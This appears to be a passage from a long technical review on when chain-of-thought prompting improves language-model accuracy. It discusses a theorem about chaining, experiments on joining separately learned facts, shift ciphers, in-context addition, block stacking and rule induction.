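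Averaging over ten runs also matters. With one or two runs, both scaffolded and free generation had larger errors than direct answering, and they had smaller errors only with more than three. A single run uses one value for each intermediate variable, and that value may be unlikely. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting also uses a single chain, but its steps are often certain, as in the Paris example, and in those cases every run should follow the same path.

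### A theorem about the gap

The paper also proves that chaining can reduce error in a simplified case, where the variables form a single line, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃ and so on, and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. The learner minimises a loss with two terms. One rewards predictions that match the data, and the other pulls every prediction towards a uniform guess, which gives all values the same probability.

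For neighbouring variables, the best compromise is a mixture of the truth and the uniform guess. Let w be the weight on the truth, somewhere between 0 and 1. If a variable has m possible values, the learner predicts

w × (true probability) + (1 − w) × 1/m.

Variables further apart never appear together, so the data term has no effect. Only the uniform term remains, and the direct answer is a guess that gives each value probability 1/m.

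Averaged over many runs, a chain's answer is again a mixture of the truth and the uniform guess. The weight on the truth, λ, is the product of the weights w of the individual steps. The bias, or gap between this average and the truth, is therefore (1 − λ) times the bias of direct answering, and the squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of direct answering.

For example, suppose there are three binary variables, and each one after the first copies the one before it with probability 0.9. If Y₁ is 1, the true probability that Y₃ is also 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because Y₃ can match Y₁ through two copies or two flips. If w is 0.9 for both steps, the learner estimates the chance of copying at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so the chain gives 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. Direct answering gives 0.5. The chain's error is therefore 0.06, compared with 0.32 for direct answering, and its squared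 bias is 0.0037, compared with 0.1024. The ratio of the squared biases is 0.036, which is (1 − 0.81)².

The steps don't have to be well learned for this to work. If w is only 0.5, the learner estimates the chance of copying at 0.70 and the chain gives 0.58, which is poor but still closer to 0.82 than a guess of 0.5. In the theorem, any λ above zero gives the chain a smaller bias, because the learner has learned nothing about the direct link. If it had learned something, and its direct answer put a weight v on the truth, then by the same algebra the chain would have the smaller bias only when λ is greater than v. This is the same kind of comparison as p^K > d. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a chain helps when its steps, taken together, are better learned than the direct link, which is weaker than the claim Tong and colleagues make.

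The proof requires that a uniform guess about one variable lead to a uniform guess about the next, which is true in the example because copying is equally likely from 0 and from 1. It also predicts uniform guesses about distant pairs, whereas the trained models fell back on overall frequencies. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict this fallback, and say that assuming it from the start would let them relax the condition on the probabilities. The theorem covers only the average over many chains, so it leaves out the noise that made single runs unreliable.

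The paper notes two further limits. Its models wrote chains without demonstrations, so the results apply less to prompts that include them, like those in the addition experiment. The models' world was also very simple, a fixed set of true-or-false variables, and reasoning about richer situations may need a more expressive language.

There is some evidence that text about harder problems has a similar local structure. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), which adapts the theorem to selecting training data for reasoning, compares solutions with training data using numerical representations of their content. The average similarity to the training data was 0.935 for single steps and 0.760 for whole solutions. A model is therefore more likely to have seen something close to each step than to the complete argument, although similarity is only a rough measure of whether the model has learned a step.

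### Facts that language models learned separately

The France example suggests that a pretrained language model that learns two facts from separate texts should be able to join them by writing out the connecting fact, but not by answering directly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, which could not have been in the pretraining data. For example, a model might learn that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then be asked where Russ's spouse was born.

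They created 693 such sets and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on the individual facts, each worded 30 different ways. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question, answered both with and without a chain of thought. They tested the models on the combined questions from the other 243 sets. The models learned the individual facts perfectly and answered most of these questions correctly when they wrote out the spouse's name first. When they answered directly, they did no better than chance, despite training on hundreds of examples of direct answers.

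This closely matches the result with the held-out pairs. In a further test with Llama, however, Balesni and colleagues removed the written chains from the training. The model still knew the individual facts about as well, but it did much worse on the combined questions when asked to reason step by step. Training on the individual facts alone gave the same result. Some of the chain's success therefore came from practice in joining facts, which counts against the idea that learning each step is sufficient.

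When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama could answer some combined questions directly, as the locality hypothesis predicts. Its accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other couples were placed between the two. Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt, but even this can be hard for a model. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), pretrained transformers with 8 billion weights got only about 50% on a simple question of this type with three possible answers, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text.

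*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that controlled the pretraining as well. The researchers trained models of GPT-2's size from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born, which they had to answer directly, without writing out the steps. For some people, the researchers added texts that gave the friend's details without naming the friend. Direct accuracy rose to as much as 76% for those people but stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else. The models had apparently learned direct links for particular people and no general way of joining facts. When the only added texts were ones that named the friend, direct accuracy stayed at about 2%,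 so reading written-out steps did not teach the models to skip them. The researchers did not test whether the models could use a chain of thought.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied why a small transformer with eight layers could learn two facts but fail to combine them. By the fifth layer, the model had usually identified the connecting item, which would be Hay in the example about Russ. The later layers then had to look up a fact about that item, but training on single facts had mostly taught them to turn a finished result into output. The model succeeded only when it had already used the second fact as the second step during training. Running the text through the same layers twice largely solved the problem, because the connecting item could then pass through the early layers, which had learned to look up facts about it. Writing the item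 down should have the same effect, since the model then reads it as new input. Balesni and colleagues had suggested this explanation for their own results.

However, some models can combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on invented facts about people, such as someone's favourite programming language, and then asked about real properties of the language, such as who created it. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly when answering directly. Combining the facts perfectly would have given about 64%. The people and the answers had never appeared together in its training data, so a model can sometimes do better than guessing even when training never linked the question to its answer.

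Larger models do better still at joining facts without a chain of thought. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Anthropic's Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of the questions that join two facts and 7% of those that join three, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. A perfect chain could therefore add at most 40 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on the two-fact questions, compared with 69 for Opus 4.

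## Shift ciphers: one task, three kinds of step

The experiments on addition and probability networks changed what a model knew by training it. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) instead prompted existing models, without further training, to decode words in a simple code. The prompts broke the task into steps and differed in how familiar those steps were.

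The code was a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet and returns to A after Z. With a shift of 4, "mariner" becomes "qevmriv". You decode it by counting four places back from each letter, so q gives m, e gives a, v gives r, m gives i, r gives n, i gives e, and v gives r. Each letter can be decoded without the others, so nothing carries over from one to the next as it does in addition.

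### Three ways to write the steps

Each prompt describes the cipher and gives one demonstration, which for a shift of 13 decodes "fgnl" as "stay". In the direct-answer prompt, the demonstration contains only the encoded word and the decoded word. The demonstrations in the other three prompts also include a chain of thought, and the table shows how each chain decodes the first letter.

| Prompt | First step | What the model has to do |
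|---|---|---|
| Letter by letter | f → s | Know which letter comes 13 places before f |
| Letter to number | f → (5 − 13) mod 26 = 18 → s | Look up f in a list, subtract, and look up the result |
| Numbers only | 5 → (5 − 13) mod 26 → 18 | Subtract |

"Mod 26" means adding 26 when the result is negative, so −8 becomes 18. The letter-to-number prompt lists each letter's position, starting at a = 0, so the model doesn't need to have memorised them. The numbers-only prompt poses an equivalent task without letters. For example, the question might be 5, 6, 13, 11, and the answer 18, 19, 0, 24.

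Prabhakar and colleagues made seven-letter test words by joining a three-letter token and a four-letter token, so that GPT-4 would read each word as two tokens. They used GPT-2 to estimate each word's probability and sorted the words into five groups. The most probable group contained words like "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable contained strings like "xcbrouw". With 100 test words per group and all 25 possible shifts, each prompt could be tried on 12,500 problems. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B.

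When GPT-4 answered directly, it got nothing right at most shifts. Decoding letter by letter raised its average accuracy to 32%, and converting letters to numbers raised it further. On the numbers-only task it was nearly perfect, and most of its few errors were responses cut off by the length limit.

GPT-4 could therefore do the subtraction reliably but had trouble with the alphabet. The letter-to-number chain avoids much of that trouble, but it needs about 21 operations for a word instead of seven. If every operation has to succeed, each must be about 95% accurate to match the shorter chain's 32%. The longer chain did better than the shorter one, which fits the idea that the familiarity of the steps matters more than their number.

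However, the letter-to-number results suggest that reliable steps are not enough to make a chain reliable. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in copying from the list, and it could subtract. Yet Prabhakar and colleagues note that its accuracy with this prompt was highest at the shifts that are most common in ordinary text, even though subtracting 13 should be no easier than subtracting 12. GPT-4 became less accurate when it had to combine the lookups with the arithmetic, although it still did better with the chain than when it answered directly.

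The numbers-only result doesn't show how much the chain of thought helped, because none of the prompts asked for a number sequence directly. A model writing only numbers also can't produce a familiar word by mistake, and that tendency turned out to be important.

Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed patterns similar to GPT-4's. Llama's training had included chains of thought, and it wrote out steps even when the prompt didn't show any, so its baseline doesn't cleanly measure accuracy without written steps. The letter-by-letter prompt still improved Llama's accuracy.

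### Why some shifts were easier

With the letter-by-letter prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. The recovery makes sense if the model can count in either direction. Undoing a shift of 25 means moving each letter back 25 places or forward one, so the shortest distance for a shift of k is min(k, 26 − k).

One written step can thus involve several operations. Suppose GPT-4 shifted each letter one place at a time within a step, and each move succeeded 98% of the time. It would then decode a seven-letter word 87% of the time at shift 1, 57% at shift 4 and 18% at shift 12. These figures are invented, but they show how a small error rate per move could produce the decline.

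Shift 13 breaks the pattern, since it is the farthest from both ends and should be the hardest. It is also by far the most common shift in web text, because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, counted the shifts in C4, a large collection of web pages. Shift 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it, and shift 1 because it is the simplest example. Although shift 13 is more common, GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3 in that study, possibly because its training text differed from C4.

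To separate these influences, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance P of a correct answer from several factors at once:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂F + b₃k + b₄ min(k, 26 − k) + b₅C.

Here A is the log probability of the answer word, F is the frequency of the shift in C4, k is the shift, and C is the log probability of the coded text. Each weight b measures the effect of one factor with the others held fixed. The answer's probability, the shift's frequency and both measures of distance had significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each).

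Those p-values make the effects look more certain than they are. The same words recur at all 25 shifts, so the answers are not independent, and with thousands of answers even a modest effect gives a tiny p-value. The estimate for frequency also depends heavily on shift 13, because the other common shifts, such as 1 and 3, are also short.

Shift 13 also differs from the other shifts in a way unrelated to training text. GPT-4 sometimes counted the right number of places in the wrong direction. At shifts 20 to 23, for example, many of its letters were the ones it would have reached by undoing a shift of 26 − k rather than k. At shift 13 this mistake makes no difference, because counting 13 places in either direction leads to the same letter. This may explain some of the jump at shift 13, though the letters GPT-4 wrote suggest that it is not the main cause.

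### Wrong letters, right word

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's chains with its final answers. The table gives their counts, out of 100 in each row, for the most and least probable words at two shifts.

| Shift and words | Chains with every letter right | Correct answers after those chains | Correct answers after faulty chains | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 19 | 34 | 53 |
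| 4, improbable | 21 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| 13, improbable | 16 | 7 | 19 | 26 |

At shift 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 26% for improbable answers and 70% for probable ones, but it produced a perfect chain equally often for both. The difference arose when it wrote the final word. Its bias toward likely words could correct an error in the chain when the letters nearly spelled a word like "mariner", but it could also cause a wrong answer after a correct chain when the answer was a string like "xcbrouw". At shift 4, GPT-4 wrote the wrong answer after 14 of its 21 perfect chains for improbable words.

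More faulty chains ended in a correct answer at shift 13 than at shift 4, but perfect chains were no more common. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had partly memorised how to decode shift-13 words directly, which gave it another way to reach the answer when the chain went wrong.

In these counts, most of the correct answers for probable words followed a chain with at least one wrong letter, so a failed step does not always ruin the result. After decoding the seven letters, GPT-4 also has to join them into a word made of two tokens, and it often failed at this eighth step when the word was unfamiliar. Chain-of-thought prompting can therefore help by very different amounts even when letter accuracy is the same.

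### Is 85% accuracy "learned"?

If GPT-4 decoded 32% of seven-letter words correctly, and its errors on each letter were independent, it got each letter right about 85% of the time (0.32^(1/7) ≈ 0.85). This estimate is rough, partly because accuracy varied so much between shifts. If word accuracy were 60% at half of the shifts and 4% at the other half, the average would still be 32%, but letter accuracy would be 93% and 63%, or 78% on average. The true figure would also be lower than 85% if errors clustered in the same words, as they would if GPT-4 counted the wrong way throughout a word.

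Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its chains, which would put its per-letter accuracy above 85%. But in three of the four groups in the table, the final answers were more accurate. Counting only the perfect chains in those groups gives a per-letter accuracy of 77% to 82%.

On any of these estimates, GPT-4 had only partly learned the steps, yet chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly a third. This result fits much better with a benefit that grows with step accuracy, and can begin well before the steps are reliable, than with one that appears only when every step is reliable. By the formula p^K > d, a seven-step chain beats a direct accuracy of 1% once each step is more than 52% accurate.

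A defender of the claim could reply that 85% already counts as learned, since Tong and colleagues never set a threshold. But this reply weakens the claim considerably, because a model at that level still fails on two words out of three. The claim would then rule out only chains with very poor steps and leave most of the interesting cases undecided.

A better reply is that the average may combine letters GPT-4 had learned with letters it hadn't. At a given shift, it might have learned 22 of the 26 letters perfectly and the other four not at all. It would then decode 85% of letters and about 31% of random seven-letter strings correctly. Every successful chain would consist entirely of learned steps, and a strict threshold could still hold for individual words.

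One of the paper's findings counts against this. Temperature is a setting that controls how a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. At shift 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 30.0% at temperature 0 and 0.33% at temperature 1. By the same seventh-root calculation, letter accuracy fell from 84% to 44%. A model that gave the right answer a probability close to 1 for 22 letters would have lost very little accuracy. GPT-4 seems instead to have often made the right letter the most probable choice without giving it a probability close to 1, although the random choices would also have made some of the final words wrong.

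The experiment inferred GPT-4's accuracy on each step from whole chains, where earlier letters can influence later ones. Asking about each of the 650 combinations of letter and shift separately, several times each, would show directly which steps GPT-4 knew.

### Later models on the same kind of task

Prabhakar and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and models trained to reason have since become much better at shift ciphers.

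Unfamiliar shifts were still harder for o1-preview, the first of these reasoning models from OpenAI. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. It did about equally well at shifts 12 and 13 when the answer was probable, but better at 13 when the answer was improbable. It also wrote far more tokens of reasoning for shift 12, even on a set of problems where its accuracy was nearly identical. A model that can check and redo its work may thus make up for a poorly learned step by writing a longer chain instead of giving a wrong answer, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

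Results from 2025 were uneven. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o listed the letter mappings at every shift when its prompt allowed reasoning, but still did worse on nonsense words than on English ones, even at shift 3. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives Caesar cipher scores of 0.98 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *CipherBank* (2025) mixed well-known ciphers with custom ones, and the best model scored only 45.14 out of 100.

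Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested newer models on the original task in *Strategy-Induct*. They used only the most probable words, 25 for each shift, and asked the models to reason step by step without a demonstration. The table shows some of the results, in percent, and the letter accuracy each would imply if errors on the seven letters were independent.

| Model | Words decoded | Implied letter accuracy |
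|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.4 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 97 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4 | 99.8 |

The last column is calculated from the formula, so it can't be evidence for the formula. But it does show how a researcher who scored only whole words might conclude that chains suddenly begin to work at some point, when the steps had been improving gradually. Between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, implied letter accuracy rises by 13 points and word accuracy by 49.

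Chen and colleagues also found that a better prompt could make up for some of the unfamiliarity. They had each model write strategies for three example questions, without seeing the answers, and condense them into a general instruction. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 44% to 61% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 30% to 58%. Among the largest models from each family, gains were greater at the less common shifts, perhaps because the instructions covered what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet. Llama 3.1 8B gained less than two points, and o3-mini at high effort had almost no room to improve. The models that had partly learned the steps gained the most, and they did so from a clearer procedure without further training.

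By 2026, chat models could routinely solve simple shift ciphers. In an informal test by the programming site Invent with Python (2026), two ordinary chat models recognised and answered a message in shift 13 without being told the code. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took six hours to solve a harder cipher, used in an 1809 letter that Napoleon had ordered and nobody had read for two centuries. Repeating the experiment on models like these would require a task whose steps they have only partly learned, such as a newly invented cipher over an unfamiliar alphabet.

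## What worked examples in a prompt can teach

The models in the last experiments had already seen shift ciphers, because explanations of them are common on the web. A harder test is to give a model a notation or procedure that it has to work out from the prompt. Such experiments can test whether knowing the steps is sufficient for chain-of-thought prompting to help, and whether it is necessary.

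### Two familiar operations that fail to combine

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, asked models to combine pairs of simple operations. In one pair, an asterisk before two words means replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means swapping their order. When "Rich Humble" has both symbols, the model should turn it into "Poor Proud" and then "Proud Poor". The models already knew about opposites, but they had to work out from the examples what the symbols meant.

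The researchers made nine tasks by combining skills such as capitalising a word, putting a verb in the past tense and adding one to a number. They tested 12 open models, from Llama 7B to Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained some examples of each skill alone and some of the combination, in random order.

Examples of the single operations usually lowered accuracy, though they should have helped. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. More examples of the operations combined raised accuracy, as expected.

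The wrong answers suggest that the models matched the question to any example that shared one of its symbols. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and the more examples of taking opposites they saw, the more often they only took opposites. When Liu and colleagues gave the combined task its own symbols, extra examples of the single operations had little effect.

They then added the intermediate result to each combined example, which turned the example into a chain of thought. The table shows average percent accuracy over the nine tasks, with 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination. The last column shows a version with numbered steps.

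| Model | No steps | Steps | Numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 63.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 |

Writing out the steps helped seven models and hurt five, and examples of the single operations still tended to lower accuracy. For example, one model was given "Grow Respect" with an asterisk, which meant taking the opposite of each word, and a hash sign, which meant swapping the words. It correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step and kept only the hash sign, so only the swap remained. But it took the opposites again as well as swapping the words, and answered "Respect Grow".

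For the numbered version, the researchers rewrote every example as a sequence with three places. Examples of taking opposites filled the first two places and had question marks in the third, while examples of swapping had question marks in the first and filled the last two. This raised accuracy above that of the version without steps for 11 of the 12 models. The numbering added no new operation, so much of the earlier failure must have come from an inability to tell which operation belonged at which point.

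A theoretical result in the paper shows why it helps to know which examples belong to which step. If each of T steps could be any of M operations, there are M^T possible procedures, and the number of combined examples needed to identify the right one grows in proportion to T ln M. A learner that knows how the examples match the steps can identify each operation separately, so the number needed grows only with ln M + ln T. The result describes an ideal learner, and a language model may use its examples less effectively.

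Five models did worse with steps, even though taking opposites and swapping words are easy operations. This may suggest that knowing each step is not enough for chain-of-thought prompting to help, but Liu and colleagues did not measure either operation alone under the same conditions as in the chain. They found that questions about a single operation became harder when the prompt contained more combined examples, so the models may not have performed even the single steps reliably in these prompts. Llama 3.3 70B also gained 15 points from the plain steps, so not every model failed to combine the operations.

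### A prompt that taught long addition

The strongest evidence that a prompt can teach a procedure comes from *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*. The researchers gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, three worked examples of addition with answers of up to five digits. They then tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits, the length at which it began to run out of space for its chain of thought.

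Their demonstrations spell out far more than an ordinary chain of thought does. Each one lists the digits of both numbers, counts them, and works from right to left. The table condenses the demonstration for 128 + 367.

| Digits left | Sum with carry | Digit written | New carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 8 and 3, 6, 7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 6 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 | 0 | 9, 5 |
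| 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 4 | 0 | 4, 9, 5 |

The full text also explains each result. For the first column, it states that 15 is more than 10, takes the remainder after dividing by 10 to get the digit 5, and computes the carry as (15 − 5)/10 = 1.

With this prompt, Codex got 90.5% of the 19-digit sums right, compared with 9.5% for the best alternative, demonstrations with no steps. Similar prompts raised accuracy from 16.7% to 65.6% on 14-digit subtraction, and from 50% (chance) to 95% on deciding whether a list of 20 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

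An ordinary chain of thought did much worse on long sums. It broke 128 + 367 into 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495. These steps are easy with three digits, but with 19 digits each one is a long addition. A brief column-by-column format also did very badly, although it was correct and used the same small sums as the detailed prompt. The researchers suggest that it drew Codex away from memorised answers without making the new rule clear. In 182 + 376, only the second column from the right produces a carry, so a model could learn to carry from that column every time. The brief format did considerably better with more detail. A correct chain can fail because the examples leave the procedure ambiguous, and this may also explain the failed chain in the seven-digit experiment.

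Codex seemed to be following the demonstrations. Its accuracy dropped to nearly zero when every step of the examples contained a wrong digit.

They also counted which operations went wrong. Their percentages imply 78 wrong answers among about 1,980 questions of all lengths. Codex added every pair of digits correctly. Its most common mistake, in 42 of the questions, was miscopying the remaining digits of the second number. If each column takes about ten small operations, a 19-digit sum takes about 190, so a 90.5% success rate implies that each operation succeeds about 99.95% of the time.

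The prompt taught Codex a new arrangement of familiar operations, so this may not be a counterexample to the claim that a model must already have learned each step. Codex had almost certainly never seen this layout and could rarely do the long sums without it, but the researchers had chosen operations it already found easy. An earlier version asked Codex to find the digit at a given position in a list, which they considered an uncommon operation. In the final version, Codex copies the remaining digits and always takes the last one, which worked noticeably better. The prompt also relied on words Codex knew. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the abbreviations for "length" and "maximum" with nonsense, and fell a lot when they used misleading words instead.

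Examples of a component skill helped with adding three or more numbers, unlike in the word tasks. A prompt with two examples of ordinary addition and one of the longer task worked much better than a prompt with only the longer example. This is probably because the longer example shows where ordinary addition fits in the task, as the numbered steps did for opposites and swaps.

Combining very different skills was harder. In one test, Codex solved word problems with large numbers and could pass each addition to a second copy of itself that had the addition prompt. This raised the accuracy of the additions from 61.9% to 98.4% and the share of problems solved from 27.4% to 55.8%. But the share of problems that Codex set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because the markers for passing on an addition interfered with its ordinary reasoning.

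The researchers tested only Codex, and later models need much less help with addition. In Singh and Strouse's tests, GPT-4 was almost perfect on seven- to nine-digit sums without a chain of thought when the numbers were written with commas. A fair test of a current model would need much longer numbers or an invented procedure.

### Stacking blocks

Experiments with Blocksworld, a standard test of planning, gave less encouraging results. The task is to rearrange lettered blocks on a table into given stacks, moving one block at a time. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. Taking all the stacks apart and then building the required ones from the bottom up solves every problem, though not always in the fewest moves.

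Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested how closely the examples in a prompt have to match the question in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* Their simplest problems start with every block on the table and ask for a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The results table shows percentage accuracy on 261 of these problems.

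| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General examples, no steps | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| General examples, every position listed | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| General examples, take apart and rebuild | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Single-stack examples, no steps | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Single-stack examples, with steps | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

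In Stechly and colleagues' table, the general take-apart-and-rebuild prompt did nearly as well as the single-stack prompt for both GPT-4 models, and better for Claude 3 Opus. These results don't fully support their conclusion that only very specific prompts give a large improvement.

The table also contains a comparison much like the one in the seven-digit experiment. Two prompts use the same example problems, and both contain correct chains. The first lists where every block is before and after each action and explains why the action is allowed, while the second shows stacks being taken apart. GPT-4 scored 6.9% with the first prompt and 51.3% with the second, and Claude 3 Opus did worse with the first than with examples that had no steps. Keeping track of every block may have been the weak step. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that models had trouble keeping an accurate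 record of the blocks as they carried out a plan. But Stechly and colleagues did not test this skill separately, so their result, like the seven-digit result, is only suggestive.

The evidence on stack size is more damaging. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply as the required stack grew, whichever prompt the researchers used. They argue that a model that had learned the method would apply it to any number of blocks. However, a stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions. A model that performs each action correctly 95% of the time would succeed on 81% of three-block stacks but only 14% of 20-block stacks, so accumulated errors could explain a steep decline even if the model were following the method.

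To rule out mistakes in individual steps as the cause of failure, Stechly and colleagues tested models on arithmetic, where they could measure each step. They gave GPT-4 Turbo expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), with up to 29 operations and every intermediate result a whole number from 1 to 9. Only 118 calculations with two one-digit numbers give a result in that range, so the researchers could test them all. GPT-4 Turbo and four other models got every one right. Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the full expressions from 24.1% to 50.4%, but it still failed on many of the longer ones. Since it could do every individual calculation, the researchers concluded that it had not learned the procedure from the examples.

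This is one of the few tests of sufficiency that measured the model's accuracy on a step in advance, but it measured only the arithmetic. The model also had to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression, and copying was the most common source of error in the long additions. If a chain rewrites what is left after each of 29 operations, it copies about 400 operations. Even with 99.9% accuracy on each, only about two-thirds of the chains would be free of copying errors. The result shows that known steps don't guarantee success on long problems, but it doesn't show that chains of known steps fail to help, since the chains doubled average accuracy.

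Newer models do far better at block-stacking problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 45 problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 3, but GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 35, compared with 29 for the best conventional planning program they tested. The two examples in the prompt came from other kinds of planning problem and contained no reasoning. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro one example of a problem and its plan. It solved about 58% of a series of problems that ranged from 4 to 220 blocks.

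Corrêa and colleagues read the Gemini models' written reasoning and found that the models often took every stack apart and rebuilt from the table, the method that Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach by example. The models had evidently learned this method in training and could use it without a demonstration, which fits the claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps only when the model has already learned each step. It also means that block-stacking problems are no longer a good test of whether a prompt can teach a new procedure.

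### When finding the rule is the weak step

In some tasks, the model has to discover the procedure before it can carry it out. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 such questions from nine datasets. Each prompt shows several input-output pairs that follow a hidden rule, with no written steps, and the model has to produce the output for a new input. It either answers directly or reasons first.

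In one example, the list 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 becomes 41, 0, 89, and 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 becomes 22. The rule is to keep everything after the first zero.

Direct answering beat chain-of-thought prompting by an average of 5.1 percentage points, a relative advantage of 20%, so average accuracy must have been about 30% with direct answering and 25% with chain-of-thought. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of demonstrations, from 3 to 15, the gap widened as they added more.

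To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues tested separately whether the models could state the rule and whether they could apply the correct rule when given it. The models were consistently worse at stating the rule than at applying it. A weak step like this can make chain-of-thought prompting less accurate than asking for the answer directly. If a model states the right rule 30% of the time and applies it correctly 80% of the time, a chain that depends on both steps succeeds 24% of the time, which is worse than answering directly with 30% accuracy.

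However, the models' chains did not always depend on both halves. On a dataset of translations into made-up words, the models succeeded at both halves only 5.3% of the time, but reached the right answer with a chain 16.7% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B did something similar with the lists. For the input 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, it described a complicated rule about comparing neighbouring numbers that would have given 89, 21, 53, 40, but then gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93. It had apparently picked up the pattern without being able to state it.

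Part of the harm came simply from putting text before the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. Text between the examples and the answer seems to weaken the examples' influence. But on two of the datasets, real chains of thought lowered accuracy more than the filler did, so poor reasoning also contributed.

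Models trained to reason had the same problem at the time. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% with long chains of thought, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 26.5% by answering directly. Two other reasoning models scored lower than both.

These results support a modest version of the claim, that a step the model does badly can cancel the benefit of a chain of thought. They provide less evidence about correct chains with unfamiliar steps, because the models wrote their own chains, many of which were wrong.

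### How finely can the steps be cut?

These experiments support or undermine the claim depending on what counts as a step. The table lists the steps for three of the results in two ways.

| Result | A list that conflicts with the claim | A list that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| The detailed prompt made long addition work | Process a column in an unfamiliar layout (not learned) | Copy a list, take its last digit, add two digits (all learned) |
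| Chains for long expressions often failed | One-digit arithmetic (learned) | One-digit arithmetic, plus copying long expressions (not tested) |
| Steps lowered some models' scores on the word tasks | Take opposites, swap two words (both learned) | The same, plus telling which operation comes next (often wrong) |

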